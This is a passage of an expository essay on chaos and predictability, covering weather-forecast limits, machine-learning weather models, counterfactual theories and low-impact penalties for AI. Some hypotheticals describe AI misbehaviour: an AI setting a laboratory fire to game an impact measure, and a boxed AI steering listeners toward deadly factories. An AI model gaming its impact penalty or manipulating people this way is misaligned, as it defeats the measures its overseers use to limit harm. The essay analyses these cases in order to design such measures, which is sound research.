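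*Impact of tropical teleconnections on the long-range predictability of the atmosphere* (2023) gives a time of about seven years for the tropical part of a simplified climate model, which resembles the slow dynamics of El Niño. AI Impacts puts the time for the rock circulating in the Earth's mantle at probably no less than 100,000 years, and the time for chaos in networks of neurons typically at less than a second. In weather forecasts, errors of the size that forecasters make today double about once a day, as Selz and Craig (2026) report in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*

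| System | Lyapunov time | Extra time from knowing the start ten times better |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of neurons | under 1 second | under 2.3 seconds |
| Weather, at today's error sizes | about 1.4 days | about 3 days |
| Tropics in a simplified climate model | about 7 years | about 16 years |
| Earth's mantle | probably at least 100,000 years | probably at least 230,000 years |
| Inner planets | about 5 million years | 10 to 12 million years |

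### Why weather may have a fixed limit

Under this formula, making d ten times smaller always adds the same amount of forecast time, so an agent with good enough instruments could forecast as far ahead as it liked. Most meteorologists think forecasts of the atmosphere have a limit, however small d is.

In 1963 Lorenz did not know whether forecasts could reach "a few days or a few centuries" ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit to Jule Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. At that rate, the formula gives two weeks if the initial error is about a seventh of the largest possible error. By that formula, a more accurate starting measurement would have extended the limit.

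Lorenz's 1969 argument is different, because it removes that way out. He used a simplified model of turbulence with eddies of many sizes, in which small eddies change faster than large ones. An error in a small eddy therefore spoils the forecast for that eddy quickly, then spreads to eddies twice as large, and so on up. In the standard theory of turbulence, each halving of size cuts the time to about 0.63 of what it was. If the last stage of the climb takes a time τ, the whole climb takes

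τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) ≈ 2.7τ,

however small the eddy where it starts. Suppose τ is five days. An agent that knows everything except eddies at least five halvings below the largest has a horizon of 12.2 days. To push its ignorance down by another five halvings, it needs about a thousand times as many measuring stations on the map, and it gains 1.2 days. Perfect knowledge of everything but the tiniest swirl gives 13.5.

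Many meteorologists reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this fixed limit and consider ordinary sensitivity to the starting state milder. The limit makes the window of foreseeable influence much narrower. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) proposes that the limit arises because an error's relative growth rate follows a power law in its size. In the simplest such law, the rate is inversely proportional to the error, so an error grows by the same absolute amount each day whatever its size. If an error takes 14 days to grow from almost nothing to full size, a nudge of one thousandth of full size becomes a large difference 20 minutes before day 14. Even an agent with nearly perfect knowledge loses its foresight at day 14, so its window is at most 20 minutes. Under a single exponent with one doubling a day, an agent that knew the starting state to one part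 in a billion would have a window of 20 days for the same nudge.

The real atmosphere seems to combine the two kinds of growth. Selz and Craig ran a conventional, physics-based weather model called ICON five times from starting states that differed by only 0.1% of the uncertainty in today's measurements. In the most detailed version, the squared difference in winds between the runs grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, mostly where it was raining. After two days, growth had slowed to the usual doubling per day. They then repeated the experiment with starting differences ranging from 100% to 0.1% of today's uncertainty. Each reduction down to about 10% extended the forecast horizon by as much as a single exponent predicts. Below that, the gains shrank, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

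That figure is the time at which the squared difference in winds reaches a quarter of its maximum, a threshold that Selz and Craig call arbitrary. It also comes from the coarser versions of ICON, because the most detailed one needed too much computing power to run for 45 days. Other simulations that Vonich and Hakim review give about 15 days for the middle latitudes if today's error is cut tenfold, or 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics if the starting states are nearly identical. Averages over many forecasts keep some skill for about 23 days. "Two weeks" is a fair but rough summary of these results.

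### Weather models that learn from data

Neural networks that learn from decades of past weather now match or beat physics-based models at forecasts of up to about ten days, with a tiny fraction of the computation. They have also reopened the question of whether forecasts have a two-week limit, because many of them don't show such a limit.

*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) tested Pangu-Weather, an early and very successful neural network, on starting states that differed by 0.1% of today's uncertainty. The squared difference in winds grew only about threefold in three days, which left it five orders of magnitude smaller than in ICON, a physics-based model. Tiny errors grew at nearly the same rate as large ones, so the network behaves as though errors in the atmosphere grew exponentially at a single rate, with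 no fixed limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted. If ICON is right, an agent that used Pangu-Weather to compare the futures with and without a small nudge would find them far too similar on day three.

Their 2026 study covered six networks and found none that consistently reproduced the butterfly effect. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger network, showed no limit to predictability. GraphCast and NeuralGCM showed one at about 15 to 17 days, but for the wrong reason. Numerical noise made their errors grow fast at first, and this noise was spread evenly over the map instead of being concentrated where it rained. When Selz and Craig moved NeuralGCM from graphics chips to ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared.

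The six tests all used a single starting date in June 2021. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) used the same date to test four networks that produce 50 forecasts at once to represent uncertainty. In all four, errors moved from smaller to larger scales over five days, as they should. But three of them started with roughly today's level of uncertainty at scales of about 400 kilometres, where errors were already as large as they could get, so the experiment couldn't show how tiny errors develop in those networks. The fourth, a version of NeuralGCM, started with less than a tenth as much spread at that scale, and its spread didn't catch up.

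There are two explanations for the missing butterfly effect. Selz and Craig suspect the errors in the training data. The networks learn from reconstructions of past weather that are as uncertain as today's measurements, so they get no examples of what a much smaller difference does. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, blame coarse-graining, the loss of small and fast detail from the data. They tested this on a toy atmosphere that Lorenz devised later, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks of the same design, some on the slow variables alone and others on all the variables, at longer or shorter time steps.

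The networks with the most complete data reproduced something close to the butterfly effect, but forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than the networks with the least complete data. The networks that saw only the slow variables at long time steps learned a smoother system, in which errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the original. Since the toy data contained no measurement errors, the result favours coarse-graining as the explanation. It also helps explain how a network can forecast so well while getting the growth of small errors wrong. The network learns the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones without following each fast variable.

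Hassanzadeh and colleagues saw the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has four versions with different time steps. The version with a one-day step gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version with a one-hour step, tiny errors grow faster, but the forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean because the hourly version feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often and also produces small-scale variation that the real data hardly contain.

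Vonich and Hakim pose the boldest challenge to the limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the initial state in GraphCast until its forecast best matched the weather that followed. This reduced the ten-day forecast error in every case, by 86% on average. With higher numerical precision and up to 32 days of later weather to match, 61 of these forecasts kept measurable skill for 33 days and useful skill for 27.5. They infer that the atmosphere's large-scale motions are predictable for at least that long, and that small errors may affect them only weakly.

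Finding these starting states required knowing the following month's weather, so no forecaster could have used the method at the time. The inference also has a gap, which the doubling map makes easy to see. We can write 0 each time the state is in the left half of the interval and 1 each time it is in the right half. For any record of a hundred zeros and ones, even the results of coin tosses, some starting point reproduces it, because the record is that point's first hundred binary digits. A starting state that reproduces a month of weather in GraphCast may likewise store the month in its fine detail. The need for extra precision beyond two weeks is consistent with this.

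The analogy is imperfect because GraphCast's initial state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days it had to match. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which independent balloon measurements suggest the standard data understate. Some of the adjustments therefore probably correct real mistakes. But when Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the benefit peaked at four days, when error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. These results are good evidence that today's starting data can be improved, but they only weakly support any conclusion about what anyone could know a month ahead. Hassanzadeh and colleagues fairly point out that the fixed limit rests largely on simulations with known faults, so disagreeing with those simulations doesn't by itself make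 a network wrong.

### Does chaos limit every intelligence?

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson conclude that the horizon in a chaotic system is finite for any intelligence, because no measurement is exact and so d can't be zero. They add that quantum physics leaves some uncertainty at the scale of atoms even with perfect instruments, but the argument doesn't depend on this, so it also holds in a deterministic world.

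AI Impacts gives the example of pinball. If each bounce magnifies an error about tenfold, an uncertainty the width of an atom grows to ten centimetres in nine bounces, and no amount of thinking helps. It also discusses a popular story in which an AI kept in a box says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which leads through a long chain of events to factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts considers this kind of plan ridiculous, and the formula supports that judgement if the AI has to foresee the whole chain in advance. A change of tone is a tiny e, and the AI's uncertainty about the state of the world is surely much larger.

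Chaos doesn't necessarily protect anyone from a clever machine. Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's post objected that an intelligent agent would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable details, just as a skilled pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. Many quantities also remain predictable after the details are lost. Heninger and Johnson accept that this is often true of the statistics of a simple chaotic system. In the doubling map, for example, an agent that no longer knows any digit of x can still predict that, for almost every starting point, the state will spend about half its time in each half of the interval. Heninger and Johnson add that statistical prediction sometimes fails, because the statistics can change unpredictably or depend on where the system started.

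Their claim that weather forecasts are worse than historical averages after about ten days describes the forecasting systems they had in mind. It can't be a limit for every intelligence, since the limit in the simulations above is two weeks or more. AI Impacts similarly goes too far when it argues, from a Lyapunov time of less than a second, that even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within a second. A Lyapunov time is only the time errors take to grow by a factor of 2.7. With a Lyapunov time of half a second, a copy accurate to one part in a million would follow the original for about seven seconds. Some behaviour can also be predicted much further ahead without tracking neurons at all, as when a colleague predicts on Friday that someone will be at work on Monday.

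## Comparing two worlds and comparing two predictions

In the doubling-map examples, someone outside the map changed the state slightly and then let the rule run. An agent in a deterministic world has nobody outside that world to change what it does, and its actions are determined by the laws and the world's earlier state. To compare the future in which it acts with the one in which it doesn't, we first have to decide what else would have been different if it hadn't acted.

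### If the agent had done something else

*Counterfactuals and temporal direction* explains that if two worlds have the same deterministic laws and differ at one moment, they must differ at every earlier moment. So if the agent had acted differently, either the whole past would have been different or something would have broken a law. Neither seems right, as Gallow (2022) illustrates with an ordinary choice in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*. If you had chosen the other option, it seems that no law would have failed and that the universe would have begun in the same way. But if the laws are deterministic, the same beginning and the same laws would have led to the choice you actually made.

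Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, accepts the broken law. In his example, Richard Nixon, in the last days of his presidency, has a button that is sure to start a nuclear war, but doesn't press it. To decide what would have happened if he had, Lewis looks for the most similar world in which he does. In one candidate, history matches ours exactly until a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, against the laws, and everything after that follows the laws and leads to war. Another candidate obeys the laws throughout, but its past differs from ours all the way back. In a third, a second small violation stops the signal on its way to the rockets, but Nixon's fingerprints are still on the button. Removing the fingerprints, his memory of the event, the click on the tape and the light already leaving the window would take a huge number of violations in many places.

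Lewis wants the world with the extra neurons to count as the closest, because people ordinarily say that war would have followed. He therefore gives top priority to avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature, then to matching our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and then to avoiding small violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing, even in matters people care about greatly. If a similar outcome made a world count as closer, the baseline would tend to be a world that ended up much like the actual one anyway, and almost every action would seem to have a low impact.

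Lewis also hoped his ranking would explain why the future depends on the present while the past doesn't. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000) argues that the ranking fails to do this in many ordinary cases, because of how irreversible processes behave.

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ. Lewis had doubted that a world with the same laws but a different action could stay close to ours for long, since small differences grow. Dorr replies that in our best deterministic theories, a world that starts close enough to ours stays as close as you like for any finite time. The growth of small differences then helps his case, because worlds that stayed very close to ours until a moment ago soon differ widely from one another, and in some of them you blink once more. On Dorr's view, if you had blinked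 once more, the past would have differed all along, but only microscopically. He admits exceptions, such as a big comet hitting Washington yesterday, which would have required the comet to follow a visibly different path for weeks or perhaps years.

In Conway's Life, an AI that sets its 25 cells directly breaks the rules of the board whenever it changes one, so the thought experiment already includes Lewis's small miracles. If the AI were itself a pattern on the board, Dorr's alternative of slightly changing the past instead of breaking the rules might not be available. No change can be smaller than a whole cell, and some Life patterns have no possible past.

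The choice between these views makes little difference to an agent that compares predictions, because a microscopic change in the past is far too small for the agent to know about. It matters much more when we compare worlds. After a small miracle, two worlds differ only where the miracle's effects have had time to spread. If the past was slightly different everywhere, chaos magnifies all the differences, including ones that have nothing to do with the agent.

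In *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, Park imagines that a butterfly flaps its wings on Earth and a tornado forms on a planet too far away for the flap to have affected it. If we hold only the large-scale background fixed and let the details vary, we wrongly conclude that the tornado probably wouldn't have happened without the flap. To avoid this, Park keeps everything except the flap exactly as it was. Dorr could do something similar, since he leaves some freedom about which details to hold fixed. Below, the futures with and without an action likewise start from the same state, and only the action differs.

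### Letting a noisy wire decide

Armstrong and Levinstein build the alternative into the machine instead. The signal that turns on the AI travels along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The baseline is the world given ¬X. The designers can make X almost certain without changing this baseline, because probabilities given ¬X don't depend on how likely ¬X is, as long as it isn't impossible.

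In a deterministic world, the exact positions of the gas molecules determine whether the signal gets through. But the AI doesn't know those positions, so some of the starting states it considers possible lead to X and others to ¬X. The wire therefore works much like Dorr's slightly different past, with the difference confined to a small volume of gas. Fernandes's *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* defends the related idea that we should judge what would have happened from a hypothetical point at which it is still as unsettled as possible whether the event in question will occur.

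The method works only if a blocked signal isn't evidence of anything else that matters. Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a million, and a fire in the laboratory burns through the wire just as often. The probability of a fire is about one half given ¬X, and zero given X. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the AI had prevented a fire. An AI trying to make the two worlds look alike could even set fire to the laboratory half the time to improve the match.

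One possible remedy, which Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote, is to ask what X would cause instead of what it is evidence for, but they use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity. They also note that people who find the AI still off will probably try to turn it on again, so the baseline world might soon contain a running AI too.

Even with a perfect wire, a complete description of the world given X never matches one given ¬X, because only one of them includes the running AI. A useful comparison therefore has to cover only chosen variables, such as where a hurricane strikes. From here on, a "future" means the values of those variables.

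### Three ways to measure the difference

Let s be the unknown starting state (including the laws, if the agent is unsure of them) and b(s) the probability the agent gives it. Let F₁(s) be the future that follows from s if the agent acts, and F₀(s) the future if it takes the null action. Let d be 0 when two futures agree and 1 when they differ.

The **same-world difference** compares the two futures of each possible starting state and averages the results:

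Σ b(s) d(F₁(s), F₀(s)).

With this choice of d, it is the probability that the action changes the future.

The **belief difference** compares two complete predictions. Let P₁(A) be the total probability of the starting states from which acting leads to a future in the set A, and define P₀(A) in the same way for the null action. The belief difference is the total variation distance between the two predictions,

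max |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|,

where the maximum is over all sets of futures A.

An agent might instead simulate the two courses separately and guess the unknown starting state afresh each time. On average this gives the **independent-draw difference**:

Σ Σ b(s) b(s′) d(F₁(s), F₀(s′)).

Suppose a hurricane will hit exactly one of ten coasts, numbered 1 to 10, and the agent thinks each is equally likely. One action moves the hurricane to the next coast, from 1 to 2 and so on, and from 10 back to 1. Another sends it to coast 1 wherever it was heading.

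| Action | Same-world difference | Belief difference | Independent-draw difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null action | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Move it to the next coast | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Send it to coast 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The independent-draw difference is useless here. It is the same for all three actions and is well above zero even for doing nothing, because two separate guesses about the weather usually differ. It can be corrected by doubling it and then subtracting, for each prediction, the average difference between two independent draws from that prediction. The result is Σ (P₁(w) − P₀(w))², summed over the futures w. This is zero exactly when the two predictions are the same, so the corrected version is another kind of belief difference.

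The other two measures give different results for the action that moves the hurricane to the next coast. The action certainly changes which coast the hurricane hits, but each coast's probability of being hit stays at one tenth.

### Estimate first, subtract afterwards

Armstrong wanted the belief difference. For each group W of similar worlds, the AI should estimate P(W|X), then P(W|¬X), and only then take the difference. He warned against estimating the size of the difference directly. An AI might suspect that being turned on would cause a hurricane somewhere else, but have no idea where. It would then expect the two worlds to differ greatly, even though it couldn't predict any specific change.

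In the ten-coast example, the result depends on whether the agent averages the changes before or after taking their sizes. Moving the hurricane to the next coast brings it to coast 4 in one tenth of the starting states and takes it away from coast 4 in another tenth. If the agent averages first, these changes cancel. If it takes the size of each change first, they add up to 0.2 for coast 4 and to 2 for all ten coasts. This total counts each moved hurricane twice, once at the coast it would have struck and once at the coast it strikes instead, so the agent halves it to get the same-world difference of 1.

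One of Armstrong and Levinstein's own formulas seems to ignore this warning. In a section on undetectable effects, they suggest the penalty

R = E′|P(g|X) − P(g|¬X)|,

where g is a possible future event, P stands for the probabilities that an AI with unlimited computing power would assign, and E′ is the real AI's expectation. Here the AI averages last. If unlimited computing would reveal where the hurricane ends up, R can be large even when the real AI can't foresee any particular effect. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the formula works as intended only if the effects are lost even to the unlimited version.

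Armstrong and Levinstein's main formula subtracts in the right order, but it measures only the largest change in the probability of any one complete combination of values for the chosen variables. Suppose a million combinations are equally likely given ¬X, and the AI makes a different million equally likely. No single probability has changed by more than one in a million, so the penalty is tiny even though the two predictions do not overlap. They want to use millions or billions of variables, so nearly every combination would be at least this unlikely. The formula could still give a large penalty to an AI that forced the world into one particular combination, and they say that softer versions might work. Total variation distance avoids the problem because it is the largest change in the probability of any set of combinations, which in this example is 1.

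### The capricious voter, with numbers

In Armstrong and Levinstein's example of the breakfast that swings an election, suppose 1,000 people vote besides the capricious voter, and the AI gives each an independent 50% chance of voting for Alice. The capricious voter then decides the election only if the others tie, which has a 2.5% probability.

Suppose also that the AI thinks the choice between apricots and biscuits affects the vote half the time, and that apricots are as likely to help Bob as Alice. The choice then has a 1.3% chance of changing who wins. But Alice's chance of winning is 50% with either breakfast, so the belief difference is zero.

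Now suppose the AI knows that apricots guarantee a vote for Alice and biscuits a vote for Bob. The same-world difference and the belief difference are then both 2.5%. Serving apricots now has a foreseeable effect on who governs, and the closeness of the election makes that effect larger. So a close election isn't enough for the breakfast to count as low impact; the voter must also be unpredictable. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on the same point in a footnote, noting that if the AI has difficulty predicting an event, the probabilities it assigns to that event with and without the AI are likely to be closer. They hope this will help separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

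### A thousand and one switches

A vote for Alice can only help Alice, but in many chaotic systems a small change can push the result either way, depending on everything else. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defended Armstrong's approach in the 2012 thread, suggested an extreme case in which a hurricane occurs if and only if an odd number of certain events happen.

Suppose there are 1,001 switches, and a hurricane occurs exactly when an odd number of them are on. The agent knows the position of one switch and can flip it. It is 99% sure of the position of each of the other 1,000, and its errors about them are independent. Flipping the switch always changes whether the number on is odd or even, so it always changes whether a hurricane occurs, and the same-world difference is 1.

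To find the belief difference, score each switch +1 if it is off and −1 if it is on. The product of all the scores is −1 if an odd number are on and +1 otherwise. If the agent is 99% sure that a switch is off, the switch's average score is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If it is 99% sure that the switch is on, the average is −0.98. For independent switches, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. So for the other 1,000 switches, the average product has size

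c = 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁹.

The probability of a hurricane is (1 − c)/2 with the agent's switch in one position and (1 + c)/2 with it in the other. Flipping the switch therefore changes the probability by c, or less than two parts in a billion.

The probability would move by 0.13 with a hundred other switches and by 0.82 with ten. If the agent had no idea whether one of the other switches was on or off, that switch's average score would be zero, and flipping the agent's own switch wouldn't move the probability.

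This depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose a single lever turns the other 1,000 switches on or off together. The agent is still only 99% sure of each one, but the number that are on is now either 0 or 1,000, and both are even. The agent's switch alone then determines whether there is a hurricane, so flipping it moves the probability of one from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

Christiano also considered a deterministic world in which the agent has limited computation. He pointed to Yao's XOR lemma, which says roughly that if limited computation can't reliably work out one hidden bit, it can barely beat chance at telling whether an odd number of many such independent bits are 1. The agent may have all the facts it needs and still be unable to work out which way its own switch pushes the result.

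Real hurricanes don't follow an odd-or-even rule. Christiano claimed only that the argument holds when an outcome is sensitive enough to many uncertain inputs.

### Why predictions can't differ more than worlds

In all these examples, the belief difference is no larger than the same-world difference. This is true in general because of a standard theorem about pairings. A pairing of two predictions draws two futures together, so that the first follows one prediction and the second follows the other, and the draws may depend on each other in any way. By the theorem, the total variation distance between the predictions is the smallest probability, across all pairings, that the two futures differ.

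To prove it, take any pairing and any set of futures A. The difference P₁(A) − P₀(A) can't exceed the probability that the first future is in A and the second isn't. Whenever that happens, the futures differ, so

P₁(A) − P₀(A) ≤ probability that the two futures differ.

The same argument works with the predictions swapped. Since it holds for every A, the total variation distance can't exceed the probability of disagreement.

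We still need a pairing in which the two futures disagree with probability only D, the total variation distance. For each future w, let m(w) be the smaller of P₁(w) and P₀(w). These overlaps add up to 1 − D. With probability 1 − D, draw one future in proportion to m(w) and use it for both. Otherwise, draw the first future in proportion to P₁(w) − m(w) and the second in proportion to P₀(w) − m(w). These two draws always differ, because no future has a positive excess under both predictions, so the futures disagree with probability D. Each future still follows its own prediction, because the overlap and the excess add up to the full distribution.

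One way to pair the futures with and without the action is to run both from the same unknown starting state. The probability that the paired futures disagree is then the same-world difference, so the belief difference can't be larger. When the hurricane moves to the next coast, another pairing would match each future with an identical one, so the paired futures would never disagree, but that pairing doesn't describe what the action does.

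For differences that come in degrees, such as the distance in kilometres between two landfalls, one can look for the pairing with the smallest average distance. This smallest average is the Wasserstein distance, and it can't exceed the same-world average either.

If an action shifts an agent's predictions by some amount of probability, the agent must expect the action to change the world with at least that probability. But it can also expect an action to change the world even when its predictions stay the same, so a penalty on the difference in beliefs can miss any amount of change that the agent can't predict.

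The inequality holds only if both numbers come from the same belief. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn, convinced that the sun won't rise without it. The tribe never skips a day, so it never finds out that it is wrong. Its predictions with and without the ritual differ by 1, although the ritual makes no difference to the sunrise. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the same-world difference is also 1 under the tribe's belief.

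### Models that make the same predictions

Judea Pearl's structural models make the same-world comparison precise. As Halpern and colleagues explain, such a model divides the variables into two groups. Factors outside the model determine the values of the first group, which together form the context, and equations determine the values of the second. A model and a context together therefore fix the value of every variable. To intervene on a variable, you replace its equation with a constant and leave the context and the other equations unchanged. Replacing the equation plays the same role as Lewis's small miracle. To find the same-world difference, you solve the equations with and without the intervention in the same context, then average the difference over the models and contexts the agent considers possible.

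Two models can make identical predictions but give different values for this number. Suppose the context is a hidden coin toss, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and a switch can be set to 1 or 0. In one model, a hurricane occurs if the coin shows 1, and the switch does nothing. In the other, a hurricane occurs if exactly one of the coin and the switch is at 1. Both models give a hurricane a probability of one half whichever way the switch is set. Flipping the switch never changes the outcome in the first model and always changes it in the second.

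An agent may be unable to tell these models apart by experimenting. In Halpern and colleagues' setting, each period has a new context, and the agent updates its belief in each model according to how probable its observation was under that model. If it sees only the switch and the weather, each observation has the same probability under both models, so its belief never changes. If it could also see the coin, it would know the right model after at most two periods, one with the switch at 1.

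In 2000, Jin Tian and Pearl published bounds on how often an action causes or prevents an outcome, given only how probable the outcome is with and without the action. Let these probabilities be p and q. The probability that the action causes the outcome, minus the probability that it prevents it, must be p − q. It can prevent the outcome only when the outcome would otherwise have occurred and doesn't occur with the action, so the probability of prevention is at most the smaller of q and 1 − p. It follows that

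|p − q| ≤ probability of a change ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q).

The lower bound comes from applying the pairing theorem to a yes-or-no outcome. If the action never prevents the outcome, as a vote for Alice never prevents her from winning, the probability of a change is exactly p − q. If p and q are both one half, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the two predictions put no limit on how often the action changes the result.

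Many definitions of harm depend on information that these predictions leave out. On a counterfactual definition, an action harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Suppose a disease kills half of all untreated patients. Drug A saves 60% of those who would have died and hurts no one. Drug B saves everyone who would have died but kills 40% of those who would have lived.

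| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients whom the drug saves | 30% | 50% |
| Patients whom the drug kills | 0% | 20% |
| Belief difference for survival | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Same-world difference for survival | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A trial that records only who survives can't distinguish the drugs, because no patient is seen both with and without treatment. The same-world differences lie at the two ends of the range the bounds allow. Most people would prefer drug A, which is a good argument against judging an action only by how it changes the probability of survival.

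The counterfactual definition has the opposite problem with chaotic effects. An action that moves a hurricane from one coast to another harms people on the second coast, even if nobody could have known which coast it would hit. If small actions eventually redirect storms, almost everything anyone does harms someone in this sense.

Recording the cause of death would distinguish the drugs without counting every redirected hurricane as a foreseeable effect. Some patients on drug B die from the drug and none die from the disease, so the belief difference rises to 0.5 for drug B but stays at 0.3 for drug A. A hurricane redirected by accident leaves no comparable sign that an agent could include in its predictions.

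### The butterfly and the tornado

Park sees the same difference between comparing worlds and comparing predictions in the butterfly effect. The philosopher Barry Loewer had described the effect as a case in which a butterfly's flap can change the probability of a storm. Park thinks this misreads the mathematics. Park says that whether a tornado occurs a month later may depend on the flap, but its probability is almost the same with or without the flap.

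The argument keeps the rest of the atmosphere exactly as it was. "The butterfly flaps" still covers many slightly different motions, and so does "the butterfly doesn't flap". In both groups, the motions that lead to a tornado are finely mixed with those that don't, like heads and tails among possible coin tosses, so they make up nearly the same share of each. Park relies on a property of chaotic systems called mixing. For an earlier event A and a later event B,

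P(B at time t | A at time 0) → P(B)

as t grows, where P(B) is the long-run probability of B.

Fixing the background exactly creates a problem, because mixing applies to sets of states that have volume, and a set that varies only in the butterfly's motion has none. In some mixing systems, such a set shrinks instead of spreading out. Park answers that this can't happen if changing the flap alone can change the tornado, and that the equations need only be coupled closely enough for the difference to spread. To illustrate, Park shows that in Lorenz's 1963 equations, a line of starting states that differ in only one variable spreads over the system's whole normal range. Lorenz's system has only three variables, so the simulation makes the claim plausible for the atmosphere but doesn't prove it.

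Park contrasts the flap with a sneeze in London just before the tornado touches down in Texas. The sneeze doesn't change the probability of the tornado either, but that is because no way of sneezing or not sneezing could stop it. The belief difference is practically zero in both cases, and we can distinguish them only by comparing worlds.

A real butterfly may be in the same category as the sneeze. *Butterfly effects* (Pielke, Shen and Zeng, 2024) argues that a flap in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas because friction between molecules smooths out such a small disturbance. If this is right, Park's argument needs a larger disturbance, but its logic stays the same.

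The probability that the flap makes a difference also depends on whether you ask before or after a tornado strikes. Suppose a tornado has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting a particular place on a given day, and chaos has made the histories with and without the flap unrelated by then. Beforehand, the probability that exactly one of the two histories has a tornado there that day is only about two in 10,000. But if a tornado has just struck, the other history almost certainly doesn't have one, so Park can say that the tornado very probably wouldn't have happened without the flap. The same is true of countless other small events at the time of the flap.

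Loewer's reading is right for an observer with perfect knowledge. Park accepts that, given the exact motion of the butterfly and the exact state of everything else, the probability of the tornado is either 0 or 1, so a slightly different motion can change it from one to the other. But such an observer would have to know an enormous amount. Park cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about two oxygen atoms colliding repeatedly in a closed container. By the 56th collision, the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe has noticeably changed where they meet.

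Park is right that the probability of a tornado hardly changes for someone who knows only whether the butterfly flapped, at least once enough time has passed for mixing. Park concludes that there is no correct answer to whether the flap causes the tornado, because "cause" can mean either that one event depends on another or that it does so predictably. The designer of an impact penalty has to choose between these meanings, because a penalty on the same-world difference counts the tornado against the agent and a penalty on the belief difference doesn't.

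## Which differences count, and which of them last

The belief difference shrinks for some predictions, but not all, as the agent looks further ahead. An agent becomes less certain about the weather with every day it looks ahead, which can make its predictions with and without an action harder to tell apart. But if the agent predicts the exact state of the world, and the laws are reversible, the two predictions stay exactly as far apart as they were at the start.

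### Beliefs about exact states

Laws are reversible if two different states never lead to the same later state, so that the present fixes the past as well as the future. Classical mechanics is reversible. Conway's Life isn't, because a board with a single live cell and an empty board both become empty at the next tick.

Let P be the agent's belief about the exact state just after it acts, Q its belief just after the null action, and D the total variation distance between them. The same deterministic laws then carry both beliefs forward, to Pₜ and Qₜ. Take any set A of later states, and let B be the set of all present states that lead into A. The world will be in A exactly if it is in B now, so

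Pₜ(A) − Qₜ(A) = P(B) − Q(B) ≤ D.

This holds for every A, and it still holds if P and Q are swapped, so the distance can never grow. Under reversible laws it can't shrink either. If B is any set of present states and A is the set of states that B leads to, then no state outside B leads into A. So P(B) − Q(B) = Pₜ(A) − Qₜ(A), which is at most the later distance. The later distance is therefore at least D, and the two are equal.

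In Life the distance can fall to zero. If an agent knows that the board is empty and adds a lone cell, the distance is 1 when it acts and 0 one tick later. Under reversible laws, the agent's ignorance can make the distance small at the start, but the distance then stays the same. In the doubling map, the two predictions overlapped except for one part in 3,072 after the small nudge. That difference disappeared at step 20, whereas a reversible map would have preserved it forever.

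Armstrong and Levinstein run into this problem with their penalty on detectable effects, which works only if even a reasoner with unlimited computing power cannot detect the effects. They reason that someone who lived in nineteenth-century London very likely had a low impact if no record of that person remains. But under reversible laws, a reasoner with unlimited computing power could always detect the AI if it saw the complete state, because the distance between the exact states with and without the AI starts at 1 and stays there.

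Their fallback is to show the reasoner a random share ρ of the data and find the smallest share at which the evidence favours one answer by an expected ten to one. Suppose the data consist of a million bits, and the reasoner knows what each would have been without the AI. If the AI changed one bit, a 1% sample includes it 1% of the time. If it changed a thousand, a 1% sample includes at least one of them 99.996% of the time. The smallest share therefore distinguishes an AI that changes little from one that changes a lot. But their formula sets the penalty R equal to ρ, which would punish an AI for being hard to detect, whereas the penalty has to rise as ρ falls.

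### The baker's map

The baker's map is the reversible relative of the doubling map. Its state is a point (x, y) in a square with sides of length 1. *Dynamics, Thermodynamics, and Time-Asymmetry* describes each step as squeezing the square to twice its width and half its height, cutting it down the middle, and piling the pieces up into a square again:

(x, y) → (2x, y/2) if x < 1/2, and (2x − 1, (y + 1)/2) otherwise.

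In binary notation, the baker's map takes the first digit of x, which the doubling map would delete, and moves it to the front of y. If x is 0.10110… and y is 0.011…, after one step x is 0.0110… and y is 0.1011…. Moving the digit back to the front of x reverses the step.

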